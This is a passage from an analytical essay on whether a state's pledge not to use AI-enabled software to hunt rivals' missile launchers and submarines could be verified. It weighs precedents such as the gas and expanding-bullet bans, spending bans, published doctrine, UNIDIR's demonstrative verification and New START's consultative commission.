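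The proposal fits Gottemoeller's claim in *The Standstill Conundrum* that better sensing and data analysis will help states verify agreements as well as find targets. The claim is convincing for things satellites can photograph, such as launchers at a base, submarines in port or drones on a quay. AI could also help analysts notice a cable-laying ship lingering in a sensitive strait.

It is much less convincing for a promise about software. Gottemoeller herself says that simple limits on hardware will not be enough when so much of the new technology is software. Better satellites will help a government count its rival's launchers, but they will also make it harder to persuade the rival that the government isn't tracking them.

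The United States and China have hardly any verification to rebuild. The Carnegie report noted in 2021 that Beijing and Washington had no dedicated channel for arms control notifications. China suspended talks on strategic stability in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks that November. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

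### What an unverifiable pledge could still do

States have kept some promises without formal verification. CNAS lists the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on poison gas as examples. The Secure World Foundation notes that the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, still has no formal verification system. CNAS finds that an agreement's legal status has made little difference to whether states respect it. States usually hold back because they fear an enemy will respond in kind.

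Fear of retaliation would do less to sustain a pledge not to search. Soldiers know when they have been attacked with gas, but a launcher crew has no way of knowing that software has picked out its vehicle. If China discovered that the United States was hunting its launchers, it could not respond in kind, because the United States has no such launchers. It would have to threaten American submarines, which are much harder to find, or build more missiles.

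A pledge alone should not reassure a suspicious government much. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington is building software to find its missile submarines. An honest American government would certainly make the pledge, and a dishonest one would make it four times in five. Hearing the pledge should lower Beijing's estimate only from 50 per cent to about 44. If a false pledge could harm a dishonest government so much that it would risk making one only one time in five, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

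A government could make the pledge harder to break by writing it into its budget. Congress, for example, could forbid the Pentagon to spend money on software meant to locate other states' missile submarines, and committees with access to secret programmes could check the contracts. Foreign governments would not see those contracts, but they would know that someone outside the navy had checked them. The Carter administration's policy had no spending ban or committee review of this kind behind it.

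A spending ban would have to depend on the software's purpose, since the navy would still need software for finding attack submarines. CNAS thinks early rules on a new technology are more likely to last if they concern its intended use, because technical details soon change. The ban on lasers designed to blind people is a rule of this kind. Lawmakers can check a programme's purpose to some extent by reading its requirements and questioning the officers who wrote them. But a determined navy could describe the work as a search for attack submarines and conceal the rest.

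Domestic law could also protect officials who reported a violation and require a named official to certify each year that none had occurred. Such rules would restrain the military more in the United States or Britain than in China or Russia, where legislatures and courts have much less power over it. American critics could fairly object that their government would accept legal constraints in return for a promise that Chinese leaders could secretly abandon.

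If a country published its doctrine, rivals could compare it with what they saw. If the US Navy said its crews would not train to attack missile submarines, an exercise that simulated such an attack would visibly contradict that statement, as would a speech like Admiral Hayward's about "no sanctuaries".

A state could go further and make part of its restraint public. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how a government can make a unilateral commitment, publish its plan for carrying it out and let others check with commercial satellites and other public sources. For example, the United States might announce that its patrol aircraft and surveillance ships would stay out of the northern Sea of Okhotsk. Commercial tracking could confirm much of this, but it would reveal nothing about submerged submarines.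 If the aircraft came back, Russia would be warned that American policy might have changed.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard, partly because each side already distrusts the other's record. The Carnegie report notes that Washington accuses Russia of repeatedly violating agreements, while Moscow complains that the United States keeps leaving them. A pledge could add to these complaints. If a NATO submarine met a Russian missile submarine by chance, Moscow might treat the encounter as cheating, even though it would have considered it ordinary before the pledge.

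Officials would need somewhere private to discuss such incidents. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which Gottemoeller told the Council on Foreign Relations was "all-important", handled compliance questions. In a similar body, Russia could raise a suspicious encounter and the United States could explain it without a public accusation. Both governments would still have to decide how much to reveal about what their submarines had heard.
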